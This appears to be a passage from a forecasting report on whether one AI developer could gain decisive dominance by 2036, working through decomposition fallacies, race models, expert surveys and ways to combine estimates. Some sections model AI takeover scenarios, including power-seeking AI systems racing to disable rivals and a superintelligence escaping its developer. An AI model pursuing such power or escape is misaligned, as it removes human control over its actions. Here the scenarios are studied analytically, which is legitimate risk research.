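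The chain rule is a theorem, so any mistake must be in the probabilities being multiplied, and a critic should be able to identify which one is wrong. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) will work a ridiculous example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied, in a response added to the post, that each of his probabilities already assumed that nothing had gone wrong at the earlier steps. Some readers objected that calling the method a fallacy let people dismiss an estimate without finding an error in it. One reader quoted a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, who recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time. That is only one person's memory, but it is a reason not to abandon the method.

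Some outcomes do require many things to happen. Carlsmith's example is a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Merging these steps would only hide how unlikely the prediction is.

A long list of routes can make an estimate too high, just as a long list of steps can make it too low. Suppose there are ten independent ways a developer could gain a decisive strategic advantage, each with a true probability of 1%. The total is just under 10%. But 1% can feel too dismissive for a route described in detail, and a reader who gives each one 5% gets a total of about 40%. People usually skip the calculation, call the case for an outcome "disjunctive", and conclude that it must be likely. This is harder to check because there are no figures to dispute.

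### Ranges instead of single figures

A forecaster who is very unsure of the inputs can reasonably give a range for each one. In 2022 Bates, a health economist, applied this idea to a version of Carlsmith's model, asking 42 readers of online forums on AI risk and related subjects to estimate the probability of each step. Multiplying the typical answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe once advanced AI exists.

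Bates then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied these together, and repeated the process 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%. Their simple average was just under 10%, but Bates preferred an average that gives very small figures more influence, and reported 1.6%. The products were often low because a single low answer makes the product low, however high the others are. For example, four steps at 60% and a fifth at 10% give 1.3%.

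Critics objected to the 1.6%. If there is an even chance that the risk is 3% or 33%, a person's credence in the catastrophe should be 18%, the average of the two. By that standard, Bates's method supports nearly 10%. Bates replied that the main point was the spread. The best plan for a world where the risk is 1% may be very different from the best plan for one where it is 50%, and an average of the two may suit neither. This is a good argument for showing the range, but it doesn't make 1.6% the right credence.

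The more serious objection is that the method mixes different people's answers. Suppose one person gives all six steps 10% and another gives them all 99%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Picking each step's answer at random from the two people gives products that average 2.6%, because random picking treats optimism about one step as unrelated to optimism about the next. When Bates kept each person's answers together, the simple average rose from just under 10% to 17.3%. Bates accepted that mixing had lowered the results, but did not think this undermined the approach. The 1.6% also depended heavily on extreme answers. Leaving out the highest and lowest tenth of answers for each step raised it to about 7%.

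Uncertainty about an input therefore doesn't lower the credence by itself. In the running question, suppose the chance that the lead grows beyond reach is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.55, instead of a definite 0.3. The main route's probability is then either about 2% or about 19%, and the average is still 10.5%. If instead the chance that AI takes over AI research is between 0.6 and 0.8, the main route's probability varies only between 9% and 12%, so finding out whether leads grow would be far more useful than refining the date of automation.

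### Signs that a breakdown has gone wrong

For each step, a forecaster should ask whether the outcome could still happen if that step failed. If it could, as with the government takeover, the step is optional, and the forecaster should either drop it or add the route that avoids it.

To check that the later probabilities assume the earlier steps, the forecaster can imagine reading in 2031 that AI now does most AI research and that one developer is too far ahead for the others to catch up. The forecaster can then consider what else would probably be true in that world and how likely the next step would be. If the news doesn't change the estimate for that step, the forecaster should be able to explain why.

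Dividing the outcome differently should not change its estimated probability. A forecaster could make a single estimate of the chance that, given automated AI research, a lead grows beyond reach and the leader keeps it. Multiplying the separate figures gives 0.15. If the direct estimate is 0.2, either the main route's probability should be 14% or one of the inputs is wrong. The direct estimate has to come before the forecaster sees the product, because people tend to match a figure they have already seen. Carlsmith also gave a three-premise version that came to about 5%, but it was a weak check because he had deliberately kept his figures consistent.

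Soares recommends also breaking the opposite outcome into steps. In his example, humanity's survival until 2070 requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% give survival only a 22.5% chance. Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but replied that survival doesn't strictly require all three. For the running question, the same exercise might produce the claim that dominance fails to occur only if rivals keep pace, secrets leak and nuclear deterrence holds. At 80% each, that leaves a 49% chance of a dominant developer, far above 17.5%. The second breakdown is wrong here because any one of the three might be enough to prevent dominance.

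Finally, the total of 17.5% (odds of about 0.21) should be compared with the semi-informative prior of 8% (odds of about 0.087). Moving from the prior to the total requires evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 2.4. A forecaster who accepts both figures should be able to name evidence that the prior left out and that is strong enough to explain the difference, such as signs that AI is already speeding up AI research. If there is none, the 17.5% is probably too high or the 8% too low.

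## Model the race between developers and read the result

The breakdown used an invented 0.3 for the chance that, once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage grows until no rival can catch up. A model of the race can replace that guess with a calculation of who ends up ahead, based on assumptions about how fast the leader improves, how fast rivals copy the leader, and how long the leader needs to turn a lead into power. In the published models, one or two of these assumptions usually determine the result.

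### What makes a lead grow

Automated AI research is the strongest reason to expect a developer's lead to grow, because each system could help build a better one. As *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out, many copies of such a system could work in parallel, day and night and much faster than people, as long as there were chips to run them. The first developer to reach this stage would speed up while its rivals still relied on human researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as concluding that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

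Selling AI can also widen a lead. Customers show a developer where its systems fail, their use produces data for training better ones, and their payments fund more chips. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson sketches how a company might build on a temporary lead gained by automating AI research first. Its better demonstrations would attract investors, and it would use their money to buy most of the world's AI computing power before its rivals caught up.

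All this depends on the leader keeping its secrets, which developers have so far done badly. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that this will be easier once AI systems do the research, because hardly any people will know the important secrets and foreign spies won't be able to get them by being hired as researchers. The commenter also expects the leader to become much harder to hack. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a mathematical model of competing AI companies in which the longer a company waits before releasing a system, the larger the lead it can build before a rival responds.

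### What makes a lead shrink

Copying an idea is easier than discovering it, and Davidson considers this the most convincing objection to the claim that a leader could outgrow everyone else. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving American training techniques. When OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to reason at length, a chart in the announcement made it much easier for others to build similar systems. Rivals can also buy access to a leader's system and train their own models on its answers. Staff who leave take knowledge with them, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI.

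Automated research could even help the followers. Whitfill imagines OpenAI using each of its models to build the next, up to a GPT-8 that it releases. A rival could then use GPT-8 to build a GPT-9, without paying to develop the models in between. OpenAI could try to stop its models from helping competitors, but Whitfill doubts that it would have the legal or technical means. OpenAI could also keep its best models to itself.

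A developer that doesn't sell its best system loses the income and learning that come from customers, so it has to rely on investors' patience and automated research to stay ahead. If it does sell the system, its rivals have something to copy. The forces that widen a lead therefore can't all work at full strength at the same time.

Copying has limits too, because a follower has less left to copy as it closes the gap. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that does its own research and also copies the leader. Gan assumes that a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, which implies that copying supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Copying then slows, so the follower has to rely more on its own research. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. The figures are illustrative,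 but they suggest that a rival that copies well but has few chips will stay close behind without catching up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers the extreme case in which every developer publishes its findings immediately, and no developer can get ahead.

A shortage of chips can also hold back the leader, because a million automated researchers are of little use if they are all waiting for computing power to test their ideas.

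Governments can shrink a lead by breaking up the leading company, forcing it to share, or blocking its purchases of chips. Cotra suggests requiring AI companies to sell any model they use internally. Governments can also widen a lead. Export controls on chips hold back foreign rivals, and a government that takes over the leading project may give it more money and protection than any company has.

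Since 2023, the top developers have mostly stayed within months of one another while selling their best systems, which fits the argument that leads will shrink. The argument that leads will grow depends on AI coming to do most of the research and the leader starting to withhold its best systems. A forecaster who expects both changes shouldn't put much weight on the recent record.

### Why speed matters

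Cotra expects a lead of a few months to matter far more once AI does the research, because faster research means more progress in the same few months. In an invented example, one developer is three months ahead of another when research becomes ten times faster for both. The leader is still three months ahead, but three months now bring as much progress as 30 months did before. If research became 100 times faster, the lead would equal 25 years of progress at the old pace.

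The rival will still reach the same point three months later, so the leader has three months to turn its better systems into power. What it can do in that time depends on how quickly AI changes the physical world. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra expects that a six-month lead in AI would probably be decisive if it became a lead of centuries in weapons technology.

She describes three views of what happens once AI can do all the intellectual work of science. On the fast view, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months and then needs months, weeks or days to produce technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, the largest gains come only after AI has also automated the physical work of making chips and building data centres, which takes years. Many sceptics expect research to speed up modestly at most. Three forecasters who agreed on when AI would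 automate science could therefore give very different answers to the running question.

Davidson's essay shows how quickly a company's physical capital can need to grow for it to overtake the rest of the world. In the example, a company owns $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion. To overtake it in time, the company's capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson had estimated that soon after AGI it would double about once a year, which would give the company only $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later added that faster doubling was more plausible if AI software had already improved enormously by then. He still considers it plausible but unlikely that a company could outgrow the world.

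Outproducing everyone is only one way to win. A developer might instead disable its rivals' computers, which needs far less building.

### The lag, attack and defence model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turn this race against time into a formula. Their model has two AI systems that both seek power, one of which gets there first. *Attack time* is how long a system needs to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently disable an undefended rival. *Defence time* is how long the other system needs to protect itself, and *lag time* is how far it is behind. The leading system prevails if

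attack time < lag time + defence time.

The time a system takes to become capable of attack or defence doesn't appear in the formula, because the model assumes this time is the same for both. Faster AI progress can still change the result by shortening the other three times.

One of their examples imagines someone who is confident that the lag will last months, that attack and defence will each take days, and that defence will take about half as long as attack. This person gives a probability to each possible order of the three times:

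| Order, longest first | Probability | Does the leading system prevail? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Only if lag and defence together exceed attack |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Only if lag and defence together exceed attack |

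The four certain rows add up to **0.92**. This is a lower bound, since the leading system might also prevail in the last two.

Another example gives each time an average and a standard deviation, which measures how far the true value is likely to be from the average. The lag averages 15 units of time, the attack time 30 and the defence time 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. Lag and defence together average 18, which is 12 less than the average attack time. The standard deviation of this difference is √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4. The leading system therefore prevails only if the difference is more than 2.75 standard deviations above its average, which has a probability of about **0.003**. The model is the same as before, but the lag is now shorter than the attack time instead of much longer.

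The formula can also help with the running question if attack time means the time a developer needs to become able to overrule everyone else, including governments with nuclear weapons. The lag is how long the nearest rival takes to match the leader's systems, and defence time is how long that rival then needs to make itself safe. Suppose attack time averages 24 months, the lag 3 months and defence time 12 months, each with a standard deviation of a third of its average. These invented figures give the leader a 16% chance of prevailing.

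| Change to the averages | Chance that the leader prevails |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Lag of 6 months instead of 3 | 26% |
| Defence time of 6 months instead of 12 | 4% |
| Attack time of 36 months instead of 24 | 5% |
| Attack time of 12 months instead of 24 | 70% |

Commentators mostly discuss the lag, because published test scores make it fairly easy to measure. But in this model, doubling the lag changes the result much less than halving the attack time, for which there are no measurements. The 16% is close to the 15% in the breakdown for the lead growing beyond reach and the leader keeping it. That agreement is not evidence for either figure, since both come from invented inputs.

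Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that in cybersecurity, attackers have the advantage when both sides spend little, because an attacker needs only one weakness that the defender hasn't found. With enough money, a defender can find and fix most of its weaknesses, and the advantage may shift.

More rivals make it harder for the leader to prevail. The leader has to divide its resources among several attacks, and all of them must succeed. If the leader has an independent 16% chance of beating each of two rivals, its chance of beating both is under 3%. A breakthrough that works against one rival would probably work against the other, though, so the true figure is likely higher.

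The basic model also assumes that the leading system always attacks. This matters little here, because the running question is only whether a developer could get its way if it tried. The assumption would be a serious flaw in a forecast of conflict, and later versions of the model let each system weigh the risks.

### RAND's simulation of economic dominance

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, studies when an early lead keeps growing by itself. The competitors are two countries or blocs of countries instead of two companies. The model tracks several gaps between them:

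- The technology gap is how much better the leader's AI is.
- The deployment gap is how much more widely the leader's economy uses AI.
- The hardware gap is how much more computing hardware the leader has.
- In some versions, a further gap covers other capital, such as buildings and machines.

Together these gaps determine the difference in income. The leader begins with a temporary head start, which then fades. With plenty of hardware, the gaps afterwards follow two rules:

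yearly change in technology gap = s × technology gap + l × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = u × technology gap − f × deployment gap

Here *s* is self-reinforcement, which is positive if better AI helps the leader pull ahead faster than its technology spreads to the follower, and negative if the technology spreads faster. The term *l* is learning from deployment, *u* is the extra use that better technology brings, and *f* is how fast a gap in use fades.

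The gaps close only if s is negative and |s| × f is greater than l × u, where |s| is s without its minus sign. Suppose s is −0.2 and f is 0.2, so that either gap would shrink on its own. Then |s| × f is 0.04. If l and u are both 0.3, l × u is 0.09, so the lead grows. Better technology brings more use, and more use improves the technology faster than the follower can copy it, so a lead can grow even without AI that improves itself.

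A chip shortage slows the leader by limiting how widely it can use AI. But a richer leader can buy more chips, use more AI and become richer still, so a shortage can end up protecting the lead.

Since nobody knows the true values, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Each run covered 20 years, with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and investment that responded either quickly or slowly. Depending on these settings, 20% to 24% of runs converged, meaning the gaps tended to close. In 39% to 62%, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's by the end. The remaining runs diverged more slowly. A longer head start hardly changed the share that converged, but it made extreme gaps more common. When investment responded quickly, the share of runs reaching a hundredfold gap rose from 46% with a three-month head start to 62% with a two-year one.

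### What drives the result

These shares depend heavily on the range for s, which runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so they are not the probability that AI will make one bloc dominant. The simulation again applies the principle of indifference, treating every value in that range as equally likely. Positive values make up 0.50 of a range 0.80 wide, so 62.5% of draws are positive. Given the ranges for the other inputs, every run with a positive s diverges, so the choice of ranges guarantees that at least 62.5% of runs diverge.

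The extreme cases depend on s even more. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942, or **96%**, had a positive s.

Sytsma calculates the top of the range from the recent rate of improvement in AI software, which is about 1.4 a year on a logarithmic scale, or a doubling every six months. Sytsma supposes that automated research would quadruple this rate, adding 4.2 a year. Half of the improvement counts towards the technology gap, and the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after leaks and imitation. The result is 4.2 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5.

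There is some evidence for the half, but the quarter is an assumption made for simplicity. It is also the very thing that people who expect leads to grow and people who expect them to shrink disagree about. If only 5% of the speed-up stayed with the leader, the top of the range would be about 0.10. Only 25% of draws would then be positive, and the results would look very different:

| | Range ends at 0.50, as in the report | Range ends at 0.10 |
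|---|---|---|
| Runs with a positive s | 62.5% | 25% |
| Runs that converge, all settings together | 21% | About 42% |
| Runs that reach a hundredfold gap, all settings together | 51% | At most 24% |

The figures on the right can be calculated from the published ones without a new simulation. Only runs with a negative s can converge, and the shorter range doubles their share from 37.5% to 75%, so the share that converges doubles too. About 78% of runs with a positive s reached the hundredfold gap, as did about 5% of the others. Applying those rates to the new shares gives 24%. The true figure would be lower, because a positive s could no longer exceed 0.10 and gaps would grow more slowly.

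The bottom of the range is also questionable. At −0.30, the follower closes about a quarter of the technology gap in a year if nothing else affects it. In Gan's model, copying alone closes about 11% of the gap each month, or 72% in a year. Both figures could be reasonable, since whole economies probably absorb technology more slowly than AI developers copy one another. But because the rates differ so much, a forecaster can't simply apply RAND's results for blocs to a race between companies.

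Sytsma says the results are not forecasts and that economic dominance doesn't by itself give a bloc the power to coerce others. The model also assumes that AI can already replace human labour in all work. Even in runs with a positive s, a hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to appear, and only ten years remain before the running question's deadline.

The simulation is more useful for finding out which facts matter. In one test, the follower's side imposed strong restrictions on the leader's technology and hardware once the leader was five times richer. Among runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap, the restrictions prevented that gap in 93% of runs with a negative s but only 12% of runs with a positive s. Whether governments can still stop a growing lead therefore depends largely on s, so evidence about s helps a forecaster more than evidence about the length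 of the head start.

### Correct for the chance that the model is wrong

A model gives the probability of an outcome on the assumption that the model itself is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the chance that it isn't:

P(outcome) = P(outcome, if sound) × P(sound) + P(outcome, if unsound) × P(unsound).

As an invented example, suppose a model gives a 2% chance of a dominant developer, and a forecaster who is 80% confident in the model would put the chance at 15% if it is wrong. The corrected probability is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 15%, or 4.6%, more than twice the model's figure. Nearly two thirds of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

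The 15% has to come from something other than the model, such as precedents or a breakdown into steps. A forecaster who gets it by adjusting the model's inputs is still relying on the model.

Ord and colleagues point out that the correction matters most for extreme probabilities. With the same 80% and 15%, a result of 0.3% rises more than tenfold, to 3.2%, and a result of 92% falls to about 77%. A result of 17.5% only falls to 17%.

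To decide how far to trust a model, they suggest assessing the theory behind it, the model itself, and the calculations separately. For RAND's simulation, the theory is that feedback between technology, use and income determines who pulls ahead, and the model is the set of equations for two blocs. If the theory has a 90% chance of being adequate, the model has a 90% chance given the theory, and the calculations have a 99% chance of being correct (these numbers are also invented), the chance that all three are sound is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about 80%.

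Calculations deserve less trust than people usually give them. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which roughly 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. In models of an AI race, the theory and equations are much less reliable than the arithmetic, because nobody has been able to test them against a past case. Overall confidence of 50% in such a model seems more realistic than 80%. Using 50% would raise the estimate from 2% to 8.5%, nearly all of it from the forecaster's other evidence.

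### Sensitivity checks

A forecaster can find most of these problems with a few checks before using a model's result:

- Move each input from its lowest plausible value to its highest, one at a time, and see which changes the answer most. Further research should start with that input.
- Move the ends of the ranges as well. An average over thousands of random draws can look robust when it depends mainly on where one range stops.
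- Work out which results the ranges guarantee before running the simulation.
- Change linked inputs together. Better secrecy lengthens the lag and may also lengthen defence time, because rivals don't know what they need to defend against.
- Try a different equation. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster as the gap widened, some leads that grow without limit in the model would level off at a very large but finite size.
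- Compare the model's outcome, competitors and deadline with those in the question. A 20-year income gap between two blocs is a long way from one developer overpowering every government before the end of 2036.

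## Use and combine other people's estimates

All the figures for the running question so far come from one forecaster's reasoning. Other people have published estimates of when advanced AI will arrive, and a few have estimated how likely one power is to become dominant. Some of them know things the forecaster doesn't, so their figures are evidence. How strong that evidence is depends on exactly which question they answered and where they got their views.

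### Estimates of when advanced AI will arrive

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is a good place to start. In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed AI scientists, economists and other experts, along with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. It defined AGI as a system on the market that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

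The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Experts put a 25% chance on arrival by 2039 if AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying that by the 0.8 chance of arrival before 2100 gives an unconditional chance of about 20% for 2039. The chance for the end of 2036 must be lower, but the earlier calculations used an invented 60% for transformative AI by that date. Part of the gap comes from different definitions. The panel's event requires a product on sale and a majority that recognises it, whereas this report counts transformative AI as having arrived when a system first exists, even in secret.

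The 20% is only approximate, because multiplying medians can mislead. Suppose three experts put the chance that AGI arrives at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance that it arrives early, if it arrives at all, at 10%, 50% and 90%. Both medians are 50%, so multiplying them gives 25%. But multiplying each expert's own two estimates gives 9%, 25% and 9%, and the median of those is 9%.

Another question in the same survey is closer to the definition of transformative AI. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that by 2040 AI's impact would be on the level of agriculture and an 11% chance that it would be on the level of the rise of humans, which adds up to 35% for an impact at least as large as agriculture's. This is well above 20%, partly because a few high answers raise an average more than a median, and partly because AI might transform society without meeting the AGI definition.

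Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group led by Kokotajlo, expect much faster progress. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, and it could come years before AGI on the panel's definition. The project has since clarified that it assumes development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so its dates leave out any slowdown a government might impose.

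Company leaders also give early dates for AGI. Sarma and colleagues noted in early 2026 that some credible forecasters, including leaders of the top companies, expected AGI within one to four years. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found that nearly all of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

Some gaps of this kind arise because the forecasts are about different events, not because the forecasters disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* compares Altman's remark that ten-person companies worth a billion dollars would appear "pretty soon" with the median expert's date of 2032. But the panel's question required three companies, each with no more than five employees and a value of at least $10 billion, so someone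 could agree with both forecasts.

These dates don't show how quickly AI would improve after it arrived, which matters at least as much for dominance. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts about this in 2012 and 2013 (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after high-level machine intelligence. Rivals would have plenty of time to catch up if the gap were 25 years, but might not if it were six months.

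### How the wording changes the answer

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a late 2023 survey that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task and when they would be able to do all human labour. The median answers were 2047 and 2116. An occupation is a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, yet they are 69 years apart. The difference in wording is a more likely cause than the time that economic deployment takes, which is how Sarma and colleagues explain the later date. The survey told respondents to consider what would be feasible and to ignore adoption. Perhaps people asked about "every task" think of separate exercises that a machine could pass one by one, while people asked about "all labour" think of surgeons and plumbers.

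Sarma and colleagues report that framing moved the answers by 10 to 15 years, even with one definition. For example, a survey can ask for the year by which the chance reaches 50%, or for the chance by a given year. Answers to the two questions should produce the same curve, but they produce different ones.

The researchers' figures for human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, have the same problem. Grace and colleagues gave each person one of three wordings. The median was 5% when the cause was future AI advances in general, and 10% when it was human inability to control AI. The outcome can't be more likely to result from the narrower cause than from the broader one that includes it. Different people answered each version, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but a reader who saw only one median could misjudge the researchers' views by a factor of two.

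The wording of a question affects people's answers far more when the probabilities are very small. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, members of the public gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages, but less than one in ten million when they answered in odds and were shown examples of very unlikely events. Among 88 superforecasters in the tournament, the median probability of extinction caused by AI was 0.38%, but the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero answer. Nobody has the experience to distinguish one in a billion from one in a trillion, so people who give such answers mostly mean that they don't believe it will happen.

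Survey results can also be misreported. In its first survey, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would later choose each description as the best match. It then reported the average answers as probabilities, including 23% for rapid progress. Critics pointed out that a vote share isn't a probability. Someone who is 51% sure of progress so spectacular that everybody would recognise it, and 49% sure of almost none, has no sensible single vote share to report. The institute corrected its wording, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. Critics also objected that even the slow scenario was demanding, with AI able to do about half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs, and that people who expected less had no option of their own. One of the survey's authors, not speaking for the institute,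 replied that "best matching" covers slower progress too.

Estimates also depend on the time period they cover and the pace of AI progress they assume. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity ranges from 0.08% by 2030 if progress is slow to 10% by 2100 if progress is rapid.

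### Estimates of a single dominant developer

Hardly anyone has published a probability for anything like the running question, and nobody seems to have published one for the question itself. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, interviewed senior national security leaders for OpenAI about AI and the balance of power. None was confident of predicting the outcome, and the paper avoids forecasts. The few figures that exist cover different events:

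| Source | Estimate | What must happen | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthis | 75% | One superintelligence has no equal until it is more powerful than any single government | None |
| Play-money market | 64% | The same | None |
| Metaculus | 33% | Transformative AI leads to a singleton | 2050 |
| Kokotajlo's 2019 essay | 30% or more | One project could gain a decisive strategic advantage | None |

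The highest figure comes from *My Answers to the Big Questions* (Anthis, 2021), a list of personal credences that Anthis still updates. Anthis raised the figure from 65% to 70% in 2023 and to 75% in 2024, citing shorter AI timelines both times. Being stronger than any one government is much easier than overruling all of them together. The power also belongs to the AI system, which may have escaped its developer, and in that case the answer to the running question would be no.

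Eighteen traders on the play-money market *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period* gave the same statement a 64% probability. The market's wording came from Anthis, who also helped clarify the terms in the discussion. One trader objected that several superintelligences might each excel in different fields, with none superior overall.

On the forecasting platform Metaculus, 59 people put the chance at 33% in *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023). A singleton could also be a world government that countries formed by treaty. An earlier copy of the page shows 50%, with a range from 17% to 74%, when 54 people had answered. The estimate fell by 17 points while only five more people answered, so it can't be very settled. Kokotajlo's event is the closest to the running question, but he later wrote that a key argument in the essay was flawed.

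*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a workshop at which six professional forecasters and five policy experts considered who would build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. On average, they gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would build and acquire the system, assuming it is built in the United States by 2035. Their average 90% interval was 11% to 61%. This estimate helps with the state-run row of the partition, though building the first such system falls far short of dominance.

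*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, by Brandt and Segal, reports that 46% of foreign-policy experts expect only a few actors to be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, while 54% expect dozens. These figures are shares of experts, not probabilities. If all 350 experts had thought there was a 46% chance of only a few actors, they would all have predicted dozens.

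A forecaster can try to convert the Metaculus figure. Suppose transformative AI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2050, half of the singletons it leads to would come from one developer's advantage, and 40% of those would come before the end of 2036. Multiplying the Metaculus figure by these gives 0.33 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4, or about **5%**. The last three inputs are invented, and together they cut the published figure by more than four fifths. The product also leaves out cases where a developer gains a decisive advantage but never uses it to create a singleton.

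### Selection, incentives and shared sources

Survey respondents may differ from the people they are meant to represent. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, emailed 8,000 authors from top machine-learning conferences and offered each a $50 gift card, but only 120 agreed to take part. In an invented example, if those 120 put a risk at 20% on average and the other 7,880 would have put it at 5%, the published average would be 20% rather than the 5.2% for all 8,000.

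People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to work on its dangers, and sceptics often refuse to give a number. Published estimates therefore come disproportionately from people who take the outcome seriously. The simplest correction is to compare them with estimates from a group chosen for some other reason, such as superforecasters, and to treat the difference as a measure of how much selection might matter.

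Bayes' rule shows how much to discount statements by people with a stake in the answer. Suppose a chief executive has a 0.8 probability of announcing that AGI is less than four years away if that is true, and a 0.5 probability if it is false, because the announcement pleases investors. The likelihood ratio is 1.6, which raises a credence from 20% to 29%. The announcement is still some evidence because the company can see its own unreleased systems.

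Company leaders have a different incentive when the outcome is dominance. A chief executive who predicted that the company would soon be able to overrule every government would give those governments a reason to seize it, so leaders' silence is very weak evidence that they think dominance is impossible. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

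People also copy each other's estimates. In one passage of Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander settles on an estimate that "won't make the smart experts shout at me too hard". This is a sensible way to choose a number, and Alexander is unusually open about it, but treating his estimate as additional evidence for the experts' view would count the experts twice.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *n* people's errors are equally large and have a correlation of *r* with one another, their average is only as accurate as that of

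n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent people. With a correlation of 0.5, the 59 forecasters on Metaculus are worth about two. Even with a correlation of 0.1 they are worth fewer than nine. Nobody knows the true correlation, but people who read the same few scenarios and see the crowd's current estimate before they answer are unlikely to have a low one. Finding two people who reached their views separately is worth more than adding another hundred from the same forum. For the same reason, Anthis and the play-money market should share one vote.

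### How to combine the figures

Suppose three forecasters answer the same question with 1%, 10% and 50%. Ways to combine their answers include the *mean* (the ordinary average), the *median* (the middle answer) and the *geometric mean of odds*. The last requires converting each answer to odds, multiplying the three odds, taking the cube root, and converting the result back to a probability. Here the odds are 1/99, 1/9 and 1. Their product is about 0.00112, and its cube root is about 0.104. Odds of 0.104 correspond to a probability of 9.4%.

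| Rule | 1%, 10% and 50% | With a fourth answer of one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20% | 15% |
| Median | 10% | 5.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 9.4% | 0.02% |

The mean is right if one of the three people has the correct model and each is equally likely to be that person. Also, if each person's probabilities for a full set of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to 100%, the averages do too. But high estimates dominate the mean. Here the 50% supplies more than four fifths of the total, so one person's careless overestimate can largely determine the result.

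The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to differences between small probabilities. It is defensible when the forecasters have thought hard about whether the answer is 1% or 0.1%, and have different evidence for their views. It also fits well with Bayes' rule. If new evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3, the geometric mean rises to 24% whether the three answers are updated before or after they are combined. The arithmetic mean rises to 34% if they are updated first and 43% if they are combined first. But a single absurdly low answer can pull the geometric mean far down, as the table shows, and an answer of zero makes it zero. It is therefore a bad choice for surveys like the 2022 tournament, unless someone first sets a minimum value for the answers.

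The median is the safest rule when some people may be careless or may be exaggerating to influence the result. It ignores how far away the other answers are, so a median of 10% would stay at 10% even if the highest forecaster said 99%. But when outcomes cover every possibility without overlapping, their medians may not add up to 100%. If three people give three such outcomes 60%, 30% and 10%, each in a different order, every outcome can get each figure once. All the medians are then 30%, and the total is 90%.

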